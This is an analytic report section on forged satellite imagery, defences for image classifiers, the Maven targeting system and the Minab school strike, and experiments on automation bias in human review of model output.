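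Generative models removed much of the skilled work from forging images. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Deep fake geography?*, trained a generative adversarial network to produce false satellite images of a neighbourhood in Tacoma, Washington. The network kept the real street layout but filled it with buildings and vegetation in the style of Seattle or Beijing. The team looked for differences in colour, texture and fine detail that could expose such images. At the time, making them took specialised training data and some expertise.

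By 2025 forgers could use general-purpose tools. The Straits Times' *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, a report by the news agency AFP, says that fake satellite images followed the four-day war between India and Pakistan that year. More appeared after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Three fakes from early 2026 show how researchers and companies caught them:

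| What the image claimed to show | What gave it away |
|---|---|
| A destroyed US radar at a base in Qatar | Cars parked exactly as in a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain |
| An air strike on the painted outline of an aircraft in Iran | Meaningless coordinates, and a hidden watermark from Google's AI |
| A burning civilian terminal at Niamey airport in Niger | Satellite images that the company Vantor had taken itself |

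The Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, posted the image of the radar. It drew nearly a million views on the newspaper's account, and more as others shared it. The image was forged, but Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online amid US-Iran war* reports that genuine images from Planet Labs, another satellite company, did show damage to the American system. An analyst who finds that an image is fake therefore still has to investigate the claim it was used to support.

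On 30 July 2026 Google made forgery easier still by adding an image generator to Google Earth. A user could zoom in on a place and type a description of what to add. Because the tool worked from real images, the fake object appeared at real coordinates and in suitable light. Matt Korda created a fake Russian missile silo and displayed it beside a real one in the Federation of American Scientists' *Google Introduces Deepfake Satellite Imagery* (2026). According to IBTimes UK's *Google Scraps AI Satellite Images Within 24 Hours*, another researcher, Henk van Ess, asked for a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater in Gaza, and the tool blocked neither request. Google withdrew the tool within a day.

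For the IAEA, the danger comes mainly from information supplied by outsiders, including member states. Parada and colleagues warn that a state could use AI to forge images that falsely implicate a rival or conceal its own activities. In 2003, the agency told the UN Security Council that documents it had received, which described a sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq, were not authentic.

Forging an image to accuse a rival is much easier than forging one to hide a plant. An accuser needs only one picture, although inspectors can then check it by ordering their own image of the same place. To hide a plant, a state would have to alter the images held by every company that photographs it, or break into the systems of the agency that buys them.

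Genuine images may also become less convincing. Jake Godin, a researcher at Bellingcat, told IBTimes UK that satellite images had been "kind of a safe bet" because they were hard to fake. As fakes become common, a state confronted with real photographs of a secret site can more plausibly claim that AI made them.

### How well software detects forgeries

People exposed most of these fakes by finding the original image or noticing details that made no sense. Brady Africk, a researcher quoted by AFP, lists odd angles, blurred details and invented features as typical signs of an AI-generated image. Better generators will leave fewer of these signs, and forgers who edit an image by hand may leave none.

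Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID in the images its models produce, and anyone can use Google's software to check for it. AFP found the watermark in the fake air strike. But a watermark can identify only images from companies that use it, and tools to remove it exist. When Google cited SynthID as a protection for its Google Earth tool, researchers quickly showed that the check was unreliable, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Finding a watermark is good evidence that an image is artificial, but an image without one may still be fake.

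Other software looks for traces of editing in the pixels. These detectors can score well on benchmark collections, but they often perform worse on new methods of manipulation or images from a different source. Software that detects buildings has the same problem with distribution shift, but here forgers also have an incentive to keep changing their methods.

The usefulness of forgery detectors also depends on where an image comes from. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of forgeries and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine images. Among 1,000 images from social media, of which 200 are forged, it would flag 180 forgeries and 40 genuine images, so 82 per cent of its flags would be correct. Among 1,000 images bought from satellite companies, of which one is forged, it would flag about 50 genuine images and probably the forgery, so only about 2 per cent would be correct. Such software can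 help to sort social media posts, but analysts should call the supplier before assuming that a flagged image they bought is forged.

### Precautions and what they cost

Jingjie He proposes a five-part framework: control over the quality of data and models and who can access them, more robust models, better monitoring of systems, wider sharing of knowledge about threats, and risk management that can adapt and recover. In practice, an agency would start with its training data.

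To guard against poisoned training data, developers can record the source of each image and label, restrict who may change them, and have a second person check them. CSIAC also recommends keeping a trusted set of examples for testing, comparing each new model with earlier ones, and running a new model in the background before anyone relies on it. These steps are sensible, but their effect on poisoned satellite models is largely unmeasured. Checking a few hundred nuclear sites takes little time, but checking the 1.2 million photographs on which the Missouri networks were first trained would take 20,000 hours at a minute each. An agency that starts from a public model therefore has to accept some risk.

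**Training the model to resist attacks.** In adversarial training, developers add attacked images with the correct labels to the training data. Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this on a radar model. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut the model's mean average precision from 57 to 32 per cent, and retraining it on images with these reflectors raised the figure to 56 per cent. However, the retrained model was tested on the same kind of attack it had trained on.

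Other defences can make a model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues considered dividing the training data among several models and keeping some in reserve in case an attacker stole the one in use. Models trained on a third of the data each were only 10 to 12 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all of it. Scrambling the pixels before analysis made attacks much less effective but cut ordinary accuracy by 20 per cent. Agencies with few images of nuclear sites can hardly accept either loss.

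**Adding a different kind of sensor.** A printed pattern that confuses a model for optical images should not affect a radar image of the same place. The benefit depends on how the agency combines the results. Suppose an optical detector and a radar detector each find 90 per cent of sites, make independent mistakes, and wrongly flag 0.1 per cent of harmless tiles:

| Rule for flagging a tile | Share of sites found | Share found if an attack blinds the optical detector | Harmless tiles flagged per million |
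|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors must flag it | 81% | 0% | About 1 |
| Either detector may flag it | 99% | 90% | About 2,000 |

Requiring two detectors to agree before raising a flag makes the system easier to attack, because the attacker needs to fool only one of them. Accepting a flag from either one protects against this but roughly doubles the false alarms from a single detector. Analysts could instead look more closely when the detectors disagree.

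Different sensors can also fail together. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, but two of the three failed to identify her correctly, so a majority vote would not have helped. Adding a second sensor also means paying for more images and training another model.

Checking with independent providers is the precaution with the best record against forgeries. Vantor's images disproved the claim of a fire at Niamey, and the Google Earth archive exposed the false Flight 17 images. Before acting on a picture from an outsider, an agency can order a new one of the same place or look for an archived one from the same date. Free Sentinel-2 images are sharp enough to show whether a large building has been built, but not whether a few vehicles are present.

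The second provider's image is an independent check only if that provider took it, since some companies resell images from the same satellites. The archives may have no image from the right day, or only one that shows nothing but cloud. A new image will not help with an event that left no lasting trace, such as a convoy passing through.

**Signing images at the source.** Provenance is the documented origin and handling of an image. A satellite company can record it reliably by calculating a hash of the file, as Patton and Podvig propose for lists of missile silos, and signing the hash with a secret digital key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the company issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group, publishes a standard for such records, which can also list later edits.

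The mathematics of digital signatures is well established, but everyday image handling makes them difficult to use. Analysts routinely crop, sharpen and align images, and each step changes the file, so their software must add a signed entry every time. A screenshot removes the whole record. Most older images have no signature, so an unsigned image is not necessarily suspicious. A signature also proves only who issued the file. A company under government pressure could sign a false image, and so could a thief who stole the company's key.

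Signing images that an agency buys directly costs little but adds only modest protection, because the agency already knows the seller. Signing adds more protection when an image passes through several hands, as it would if one state gave the IAEA evidence against another.

Before relying on a detector, an agency can ask a separate team to try to fool it and measure how far recall falls. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial car detectors trained on few images, uses attackers with different levels of knowledge. Attackers who know nothing about the defences give a realistic estimate of the danger, while those with full knowledge show the worst case. An agency needs both results because a defence that works only while it is secret may fail after a leak.

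Tests on edited images are cheap, but they can overstate the danger, as the RAND flights showed. Outdoor tests are more convincing but much more expensive. Du and colleagues could not try every combination of car, light and movement, partly because of the cost of staff and aviation approval. A satellite test would also need a large site and many passes in different weather. Besides computer-designed patterns, the test team should use tarpaulins and dummy buildings, which a state is more likely to use.

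Passing such a test provides only limited reassurance. If 20 independent attacks of one kind all fail, that kind of attack could still succeed about 15 per cent of the time, and the test does not cover methods that the team did not try. Zhang and colleagues therefore stress the speed of recovery. Developers can often correct a model within hours or weeks of learning about an attack, but how soon they learn of it depends on luck and on how often people check images that the model did not flag.

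## Targeting with the Maven Smart System and the Minab school strike

The US military uses satellite images and machine learning to choose targets for attack as well as to monitor other countries' weapons. Its main software for targeting is the Maven Smart System, which displays possible targets on a map and helps commanders plan strikes. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. US records still listed the school as a naval site because a database entry was years out of date, not because anyone had tried to fool a classifier. An agency that keeps a list of nuclear sites could make the same mistake.

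### How Maven works

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch, and satellites create a similar backlog. An executive of the imaging company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's images. Google was an early partner in Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir, whose software combines data from many sources, took over soon afterwards and is still the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*.

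In 2022 the Pentagon split responsibility for Maven between two organisations. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, took over the geospatial work, including building computer-vision models. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office managed the functions that handle text. In a March 2026 memo, the Pentagon gave that office full oversight of the Maven Smart System and made the system a permanent programme with its own budget line.

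The US military first publicly linked Maven to particular strikes in February 2024, according to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian casualties. The United States had just attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. The chief technology officer of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets.

The Smart System brings together three kinds of information:

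- Computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video, and the software draws a yellow box around each possible target. A user can then confirm or correct the label.
- Databases supply targets that analysts identified earlier, sometimes many years earlier.
- Language models summarise documents, answer typed questions and look for patterns in thousands of detections. Anthropic's Claude has done this work so far, but the Pentagon ordered its contractors to remove Claude after a dispute over the terms of its use.

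When a user selects a target, the software ranks the available weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack from the same screen.

This saves a lot of time, but it puts information of very different ages on one map. The yellow boxes come from a model's analysis of recent images, while a database entry reflects what an analyst believed when somebody last updated it. A commander may not notice the entry's age unless the software makes it obvious.

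### Speed, users and accuracy

Most of the published claims about Maven concern speed. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting team with more than 2,000 staff. An unnamed NGA official said that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it five times faster again, but CSIS cites no measurements for those numbers. CSIS also credits Maven with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before.

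Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

Accuracy figures are much harder to find. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers in the army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. The models have probably improved since then, but no newer figures appear to be public. CSIS's detailed account of Maven contains no accuracy test to support its claim that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

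The school in Minab was a fixed building in a known place, and the mistake was about what people used it for, so even a perfect tank detector would not have prevented the strike.

### How the school came to be a target

Most of what is known about the strike comes from unnamed officials who spoke to The New York Times in March 2026, to CNN in July, and to Bloomberg in June and September. Many other outlets repeated these accounts, so agreement among those outlets is little extra evidence that the accounts are accurate.

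The school building was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that a fence went up between the school and the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted blue and pink. US records continued to list the building as military.

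In 2019, an intelligence analyst noted the changes in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes the database, known as MIDB, as a system from the 1980s that still depends heavily on manual entries. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs it, is years behind schedule in replacing it. Others reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

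The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, its age alone does not explain the error. A 2018 image already showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's September investigation. A 2019 image should have shown them too. Either nobody looked at the imagery closely, or somebody did and the finding never reached the database.

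As the war approached, analysts hurried to update records for thousands of possible targets. Aydogan (2026), citing CNN in *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*, reports that they began with mobile targets and the sites that seemed most dangerous to American forces, such as missile sites, and left many fixed sites unverified. This order made sense for finding targets, because a missile launcher can move within an hour, but it left changes in the use of buildings unchecked. The use of the Minab school building had changed years earlier, so analysts had had time to notice.

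The Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings on entries that needed checking. Antena 3's *CNN*, a Romanian account of the same report, adds that a senior officer had to approve such an entry before it could go on the target list. CNN's sources said that commanders approved these entries anyway for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) quotes one source as saying, "It was obviously old info." The White House and the Pentagon have not confirmed this account.

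Officers at Centcom calculated the coordinates for the strike from DIA data that labelled the school building as a military target, according to The New York Times. When such data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to check them against the NGA's images. By March, investigators were examining the work of all three organisations but did not yet know who had failed to make the check.

On the morning of 28 February, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Minab school and its grounds while children were in class. In May a US commander told Congress that the school stood on an active cruise-missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The base next door may well have been active, but that does not explain why the school building was on the target list.

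### The death toll

Death counts differ by more than 20, and the number of children is particularly uncertain. Airwars (2026) also includes people at a neighbouring pharmacy in its description of the attack and reports at least 95 wounded. The investigative outlet Drop Site News interviewed parents, teachers and rescuers for its count, which the public radio station WBOI broadcast in *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Amnesty International's figures appear in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

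| Origin of the count | People killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, cited by The New Arab | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times | At least 175 | Most |
| Airwars | At least 157 | The vast majority |
| Drop Site News, cited by WBOI | At least 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International, cited by Straight Arrow News | 156 | 120 |
| Los Angeles Times | More than 150 | At least 123 |

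Even the lowest of these counts makes it the deadliest American targeting error of this century for children, by the Los Angeles Times' reckoning.

### What investigators reportedly found

By 11 March a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible and that outdated data had led to the mistake. The Washington Post (2026) reported the same day that the target list probably contained an intelligence error. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Centcom, who submitted a first report in April.

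Centcom has held that report ever since. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, adds that by early July nobody had ordered the usual last stage of a damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all relevant images and other intelligence. CNN's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review.

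The most important findings since July come from Bloomberg's September investigation. Officials directly involved in the military inquiry described a series of failures. They said the White House wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left little time to settle the targets, and the Pentagon had cut the teams that assess danger to civilians. They also said some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain where that expectation came from.

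This seems to conflict with CNN's account, in which software displayed warnings and commanders overrode them. Both accounts could be true if the warnings were in a separate program, or if commanders saw them but the staff preparing the strike did not. The published accounts do not show which explanation is correct.

That same month, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the UN report is not binding but could support a case in an international court.

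The Pentagon's own findings remain secret. The Straits Times article *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that senior officials planned to withhold the findings until after the elections, though the officials insisted that the investigation was continuing. On 22 November, 72news.ru, a Russian news site relaying an article in The Atlantic, reported that the cause had still not been made public.

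### Whether a model chose the school

The evidence that the record was out of date is strong, because anyone can compare it with the satellite images. How Maven used that record is much less clear. According to the Los Angeles Times, the site went into Maven with other potential targets and "ultimately emerged as one of the recommended Day 1 targets".

The word "emerged" could mean several things. Staff may have used Maven only to sort and display a list they had chosen themselves. A ranking algorithm may have moved the school up that list because its entry described a high-priority Revolutionary Guard naval site. Or a language model may have generated it as a proposed target from documents that repeated the old classification.

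The Decoder reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reports that Claude does not create targets directly and instead helps Maven and other software identify points of interest. Neither account shows that Claude, or any other model, selected or ranked the school. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, and adds that it is not responsible for the underlying data. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but nothing published so far contradicts it.

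Investigators might be able to answer the question from Maven's logs. They would need to know who entered the site into the system, whether any model scored it, what the screen showed about the age of the intelligence, and who approved the result.

### Would it have happened without AI?

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reached the same conclusion from interviews with former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The compound was a deliberate target, the military's term for one that analysts select in advance, and had probably been on a list that Centcom built over decades. AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti argues that software might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would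 have found the school.

The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a close precedent from long before Maven. The CIA used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. American planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the air strike killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff were spread too thin.

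Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, makes a similar complaint about targeting today. He told Bloomberg that targeting expertise had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. He saw no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

The case against Maven is that it let the military act on old records faster than people could check them. Before the attack on Iran, staff used it to do much of the work on target lists in minutes rather than hours. Some of those hours would have been spent moving data between systems, but the slower process also gave people more chances to notice something odd.

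Striking more targets each day also means that errors in the database lead to more mistaken strikes. Suppose one entry in 1,000 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. A force that strikes 100 targets a day would hit such a building once every ten days on average, while one that strikes 1,000 would hit one a day. If the United States had been able to attack only 100 targets on 28 February, the school might not have been among them, but it might still have been hit because the Guard's navy was high on Centcom's list.

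The later stages of review offered less protection than their number suggests, because the analysts, lawyers and commanders who normally examine a target would all have started from the same false entry. Just Security points out that an officer who believed the building was an empty military facility could honestly have estimated that few civilians would die.

The database and command failures are the better-supported explanation of the strike. They began years before the war, and satellite images confirm the most basic of them. Maven probably made them harder to catch by shortening the work and giving some staff false confidence. But the evidence for this comes from unnamed officials describing a report that nobody outside government has seen. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, make that false confidence plausible but don't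 prove that it was decisive in this case.

### Checks that would have stopped the strike

The earliest opportunity was in 2019. If the analyst's tool had been connected to the target database, the note could have suspended the entry until somebody resolved the disagreement. A link that only copied the note into the database would have been less reliable, because a busy targeting team might not have opened the note.

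The next check is a strict expiry date, which would keep an old entry off the strike list until an analyst had examined a recent image and signed for the result. The Pentagon's software already warned about old entries, but a senior officer could dismiss the warnings. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such systems can prompt users to obtain newer images, and that failing to set them up properly would itself break the legal duty to take feasible precautions.

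A recent image would very probably have been enough to identify the school. Antena 3 reports that an image from December 2025 showed dozens of people apparently playing in the schoolyard. Change detection could also have compared that image with one from 2013 and flagged the fence and the new entrances. According to Albergotti, the military can run such a comparison when a reviewer notices an anomaly. For a site like this one, the comparison needs to come first, because a reviewer who sees only the current label has no reason to request it.

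Checking every target by eye would have been feasible. If comparing each of 1,000 fixed targets with a recent image took ten minutes, one analyst would need about 167 hours, and a team of 20 would need a little over eight. Some sites would take much longer, but a painted playground is easy to recognise.

Software could also compare the coordinates with public maps and business directories. Targeting experts quoted by The Decoder suggest using services such as Google Maps for this, and Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Old or misplaced listings would cause false alarms, but if the check flagged 5 per cent of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to resolve, the extra work would be 25 hours. Finding no listing would not prove that a building was military, so this check could not replace the recent image.

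Staff who work to reduce civilian harm could also have checked the site. The Pentagon once had about 200 of them, according to ProPublica. The Los Angeles Times reports that cuts reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one and that nobody from it reviewed the Minab site. Such a review was not compulsory, and it is unclear whether it would have raised doubts in time, but the team's job includes mapping nearby schools. The military also has an optional procedure, target vetting, for testing whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is not known whether Centcom used it here. Requiring it for any entry older than a set age would have covered this one.

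Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, but did not say how many it had missed. The Pentagon could measure how often it misses errors by running it on the original Minab entry and several hundred other records that analysts know to be wrong.

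## Organising human review of automated classification

Agencies usually have a person check a model's output. This helps only if the person notices the model's mistakes, but some staff at US Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect mistakes for them. Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories have run a series of experiments, partly with nuclear inspectors in mind, to measure automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

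### How wrong hints affect a search

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) reports five online experiments in which people searched cloudy grey images for a letter T. Each image contained ten shapes. A true T had an exactly centred crossbar, while the other shapes had a crossbar slightly to one side. Participants decided whether each of 120 images contained a T, which was present in 60 per cent of them.

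The researchers first had 37 people search without help. Another 208 people then saw images with a blue box around the shape that a model had supposedly identified as a T. There was no real model, and the researchers placed the boxes themselves to control how often the boxes were wrong. They warned participants that the boxes might sometimes be wrong.

| Accuracy of the "model" | Images participants classified correctly | Correct answers when the box marked a false T and there was no real one | Correct answers when the model missed a T |
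|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 80% | – | 74% (all Ts, unaided) |
| 70% | 91% | 94% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 97% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 89% | 52% |

The boxes helped overall. Even with a model that was right only half the time, participants classified 87 per cent of images correctly. Some of this gain may reflect better participants, because everyone in the second group had a qualification for reliable online work that the first group did not need. But that makes the last column more worrying, because these more reliable workers, helped by a model, found a smaller share of the Ts it missed than the first group found without help.

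A detector can still be worth using when it makes reviewers search unmarked images less carefully. Suppose it finds 90 of 100 targets, and reviewers confirm all of those and find half of the other ten. Together they find 95, compared with 74 for people working alone. If the reviewers had searched the unmarked images as carefully as people with no detector, they would have found about 97.

Participants caught false alarms more easily because they only had to look inside the box. They became less careful as the model improved, and rejected significantly fewer false alarms at 95 per cent accuracy than at 50 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain, since each person working with the 90 per cent model saw only four errors of each kind.

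A third experiment, with 587 less rigorously selected participants, varied the mix of false alarms and misses. When the model was 90 per cent accurate, people rejected 89 per cent of its false alarms if false alarms made up two-thirds of its errors, but only 50 per cent if they made up one-third. People also found more of the Ts the model had missed when false alarms were the larger share (44 per cent compared with 26 per cent), though that difference was not statistically significant. Matzen and colleagues suggest that obvious mistakes keep people alert to less obvious ones.

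The time people took helps to explain their mistakes. Those who accepted a false alarm answered faster than those who rejected it, so they had probably not checked the box. When the model missed a T, people who also missed it generally took as long as those who found it, because many of them had searched without seeing it.

### What warnings and displays changed

The last two experiments, with about 300 people each, tested different instructions:

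| Extra instruction | Share of missed Ts that participants found |
|---|---|
| Classify every image as accurately as you can | 20–30% |
| Identifying images without a T matters most | 36–51% |
| Look out for model errors of any kind | 35–41% |
| Look out especially for Ts that the model missed | 30–32% |

The ranges cover models that were 70, 80 and 90 per cent accurate. The most direct warning, about missed Ts, made no significant difference. Telling people to make sure that empty images were really empty worked better, apparently because it gave them a reason to search every image without a box. Matzen and colleagues cite a similar result from Kunar and Watson's (2023) study of cancer screening. A warning that computer marks might lead people to miss a cancer had little effect, but people did better on wrongly marked images when told not to use the marks.

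The way a model's output is displayed also affects how well people review it. In an earlier Sandia experiment with a similar letter search, people performed better with boxes than with other ways of showing the model's output. But when the group asked people to compare two lists, much as an inspector checks container numbers against a declaration, a layout that made comparison faster also made subtle errors easier to overlook.

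### From letters to cooling towers

The Sandia team also tried a task closer to nuclear monitoring. Gastelum describes participants searching photographs of real structures for the curved cooling towers found at many power stations. Some photographs showed only windmills, smokestacks or plumes of steam.

When the targets were letters, a model's output improved people's performance on images with and without a target. When the targets were towers, it made people worse at recognising images without one, Gastelum, Divis and colleagues (2021) reported in *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*. False alarms caused this decline, even though the model was only 80 per cent accurate. In the letter search, false alarms had lowered performance only when the model was at its most accurate, Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2021) reported in *Not All Errors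 Are Created Equal*.

In *The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks*, Divis, Howell and colleagues (2022) argue that false alarms were more persuasive for cooling towers than for crossbars because anyone can check whether a crossbar is centred, but many people are unsure what counts as a cooling tower and so have more reason to defer to the model's box. If this is right, false alarms will be even more persuasive when the question is whether a hall contains centrifuges, because nobody can tell by looking at its roof. The paper therefore recommends testing a model's effect on people in the setting where they will use it.

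The problem also arises with documents. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Document Classification Decisions on Human Decision-Making*, another Sandia study, concerns software that suggests how to classify a document. Accurate suggestions can improve people's decisions, and inaccurate ones can make them worse. The IAEA's prototypes for sorting scientific papers could have the same effect.

### How far the results apply to trained analysts

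Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested automation bias in a national security setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to trust it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could make analysts more trusting without making them better at spotting errors, although the experiment compared people with different backgrounds rather than training them.

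Neither set of experiments used imagery analysts. Matzen and colleagues paid each participant two dollars and acknowledge that people doing high-stakes work might behave differently. In their experiments, the choice of participants made a large difference. With a 90 per cent accurate model, the qualified workers rejected 89 per cent of false alarms, while less strictly selected workers in a later experiment with the same images rejected 55 per cent. But every group found missed targets harder to catch than false alarms.

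Experiments on radiologists are a better guide to how experts behave. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was correct, the radiologists rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly, whatever their experience. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right, and even the most experienced got only 46 per cent.

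Analysts looking for secret nuclear sites also face a much lower base rate, since almost no satellite tiles contain an enrichment plant, whereas most of the Sandia images contained a target. An analyst who sees only flagged tiles can't find any of the sites the classifier missed. Even with access to every tile, an equally skilled reviewer would probably find a smaller share of those sites than the Sandia figures suggest, because people are worse at finding rare things, with or without a computer's help.

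### Review procedures

These findings support some common precautions better than others:

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Record a judgement before seeing the model's label | An experiment with trained readers, with mixed effects |
| Show uncertainty and weak candidates | Experiments on other tasks |
| Ask reviewers to clear a sample of unflagged images | Sandia's experiments with lay participants |
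| Add test cases with known answers | Indirect |
| Use an independent second reader | Medical practice; little evidence for satellite images |
| Put an expiry date on old classifications | Good sense only |
| Log who accepted what | Good sense, with a useful hint from response times |

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists and found that those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the model's were less likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. Having reviewers judge first thus protects against bad advice but also leads them to reject some good advice. This trade-off is reasonable when a wrong label could lead to an accusation, but less so when it would only lead to another satellite image.

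In a wide-area search, reviewers who see only flagged tiles know that the model flagged them, even if the label is hidden. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix flagged and unflagged tiles in one queue, without bounding boxes. Mixing them in equal numbers would double the number of tiles to examine, but the review would also give the agency its sample of unflagged images.

People follow a model more readily when it displays high confidence, according to research cited by Matzen and colleagues, so a misleading score is worse than no score. In the million-tile search described earlier, a tile with a score of 0.99 had about a 0.2 per cent chance of containing a site. Displaying "about 1 in 500 tiles like this contains a site" would give the analyst a much better idea of what to expect.

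Matzen and colleagues also suggest marking possible targets even when the model's confidence is fairly low, since people reject false alarms more easily than they find missed targets. A fainter mark could separate weak candidates from strong ones. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017) found that graded marks can be more effective than yes-or-no marks, though they tested non-experts on artificial images. But people who check too many weak candidates slow down and make more mistakes, so the number of marks must suit the staff available.

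A small random sample of unflagged images will seldom contain a real miss, so reviewers should concentrate on tiles just below the threshold and on places where other evidence raises suspicion. The Sandia results suggest that asking reviewers to "confirm that there is no facility in these images" should work better than asking them to "watch for model errors", because the first task requires them to search each image before they answer.

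An agency that adds known sites to a search to measure a detector's recall can also use them to test its reviewers, much as airport security services insert pictures of weapons into X-ray scans. The test images should include both real sites that the model has missed and harmless buildings that it has wrongly flagged. Sandia's third experiment gives some reason to think that the false alarms would also keep reviewers alert. However, reviewers who learn to recognise the test images will pass without searching properly. A test image could also do serious harm if it reached a real intelligence report, so the software has to track every one and remove it afterwards.

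**Using a second reader.** If each of two readers finds half of the targets that a model missed, and their mistakes are independent, together they will find three-quarters. Their mistakes will not be independent if both see the same box drawn by the model, or if the second reader sees the first one's answer. It is more useful to give one reader the model's output and the other only the image, then have a senior analyst settle disagreements. Since this doubles the labour, an agency might reserve it for findings that would lead to an attack or a request for access.

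Each entry should have an expiry date based on how quickly the recorded fact can change. No experiment measures how much expiry dates help, but the Minab strike showed what can happen when commanders can dismiss a warning about an old entry. A mobile launcher's classification may be out of date within hours, while a reactor's location will be valid for decades, although its status will not. When an entry expires, the reviewer should examine the new image before seeing the old label, which can bias a person in the same way as a model's suggestion.

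For each decision, a log should record the image, the model's version and score, what the screen displayed, who accepted or rejected the result, and why. Investigators could then tell whether a model proposed a target or merely displayed it. Supervisors could also look for people who accept flags within a second or two, because Sandia's participants answered faster when they accepted a false alarm. Response times would not identify reviewers who overlook sites the model missed, since participants generally took just as long when they searched for a missed site and failed to find it. If staff learn that supervisors measure their speed, some will wait before clicking.

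### What American analytic standards require

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, requires analysts in US intelligence agencies to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, and consider alternatives. An analyst who writes only that "the model identified an enrichment hall" meets none of these requirements.

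The directive also defines words of probability. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 80 per cent, and "very likely" means 80 to 95 per cent. Analysts must keep these separate from their confidence, which depends on how good the evidence is. A model's score may be neither, although it looks like a probability and software often calls it "confidence". An analyst could reasonably write that a building is "likely" an enrichment hall, and explain in a separate sentence that confidence is low because the judgement depends on one image and a detector that has never been tested in that country.

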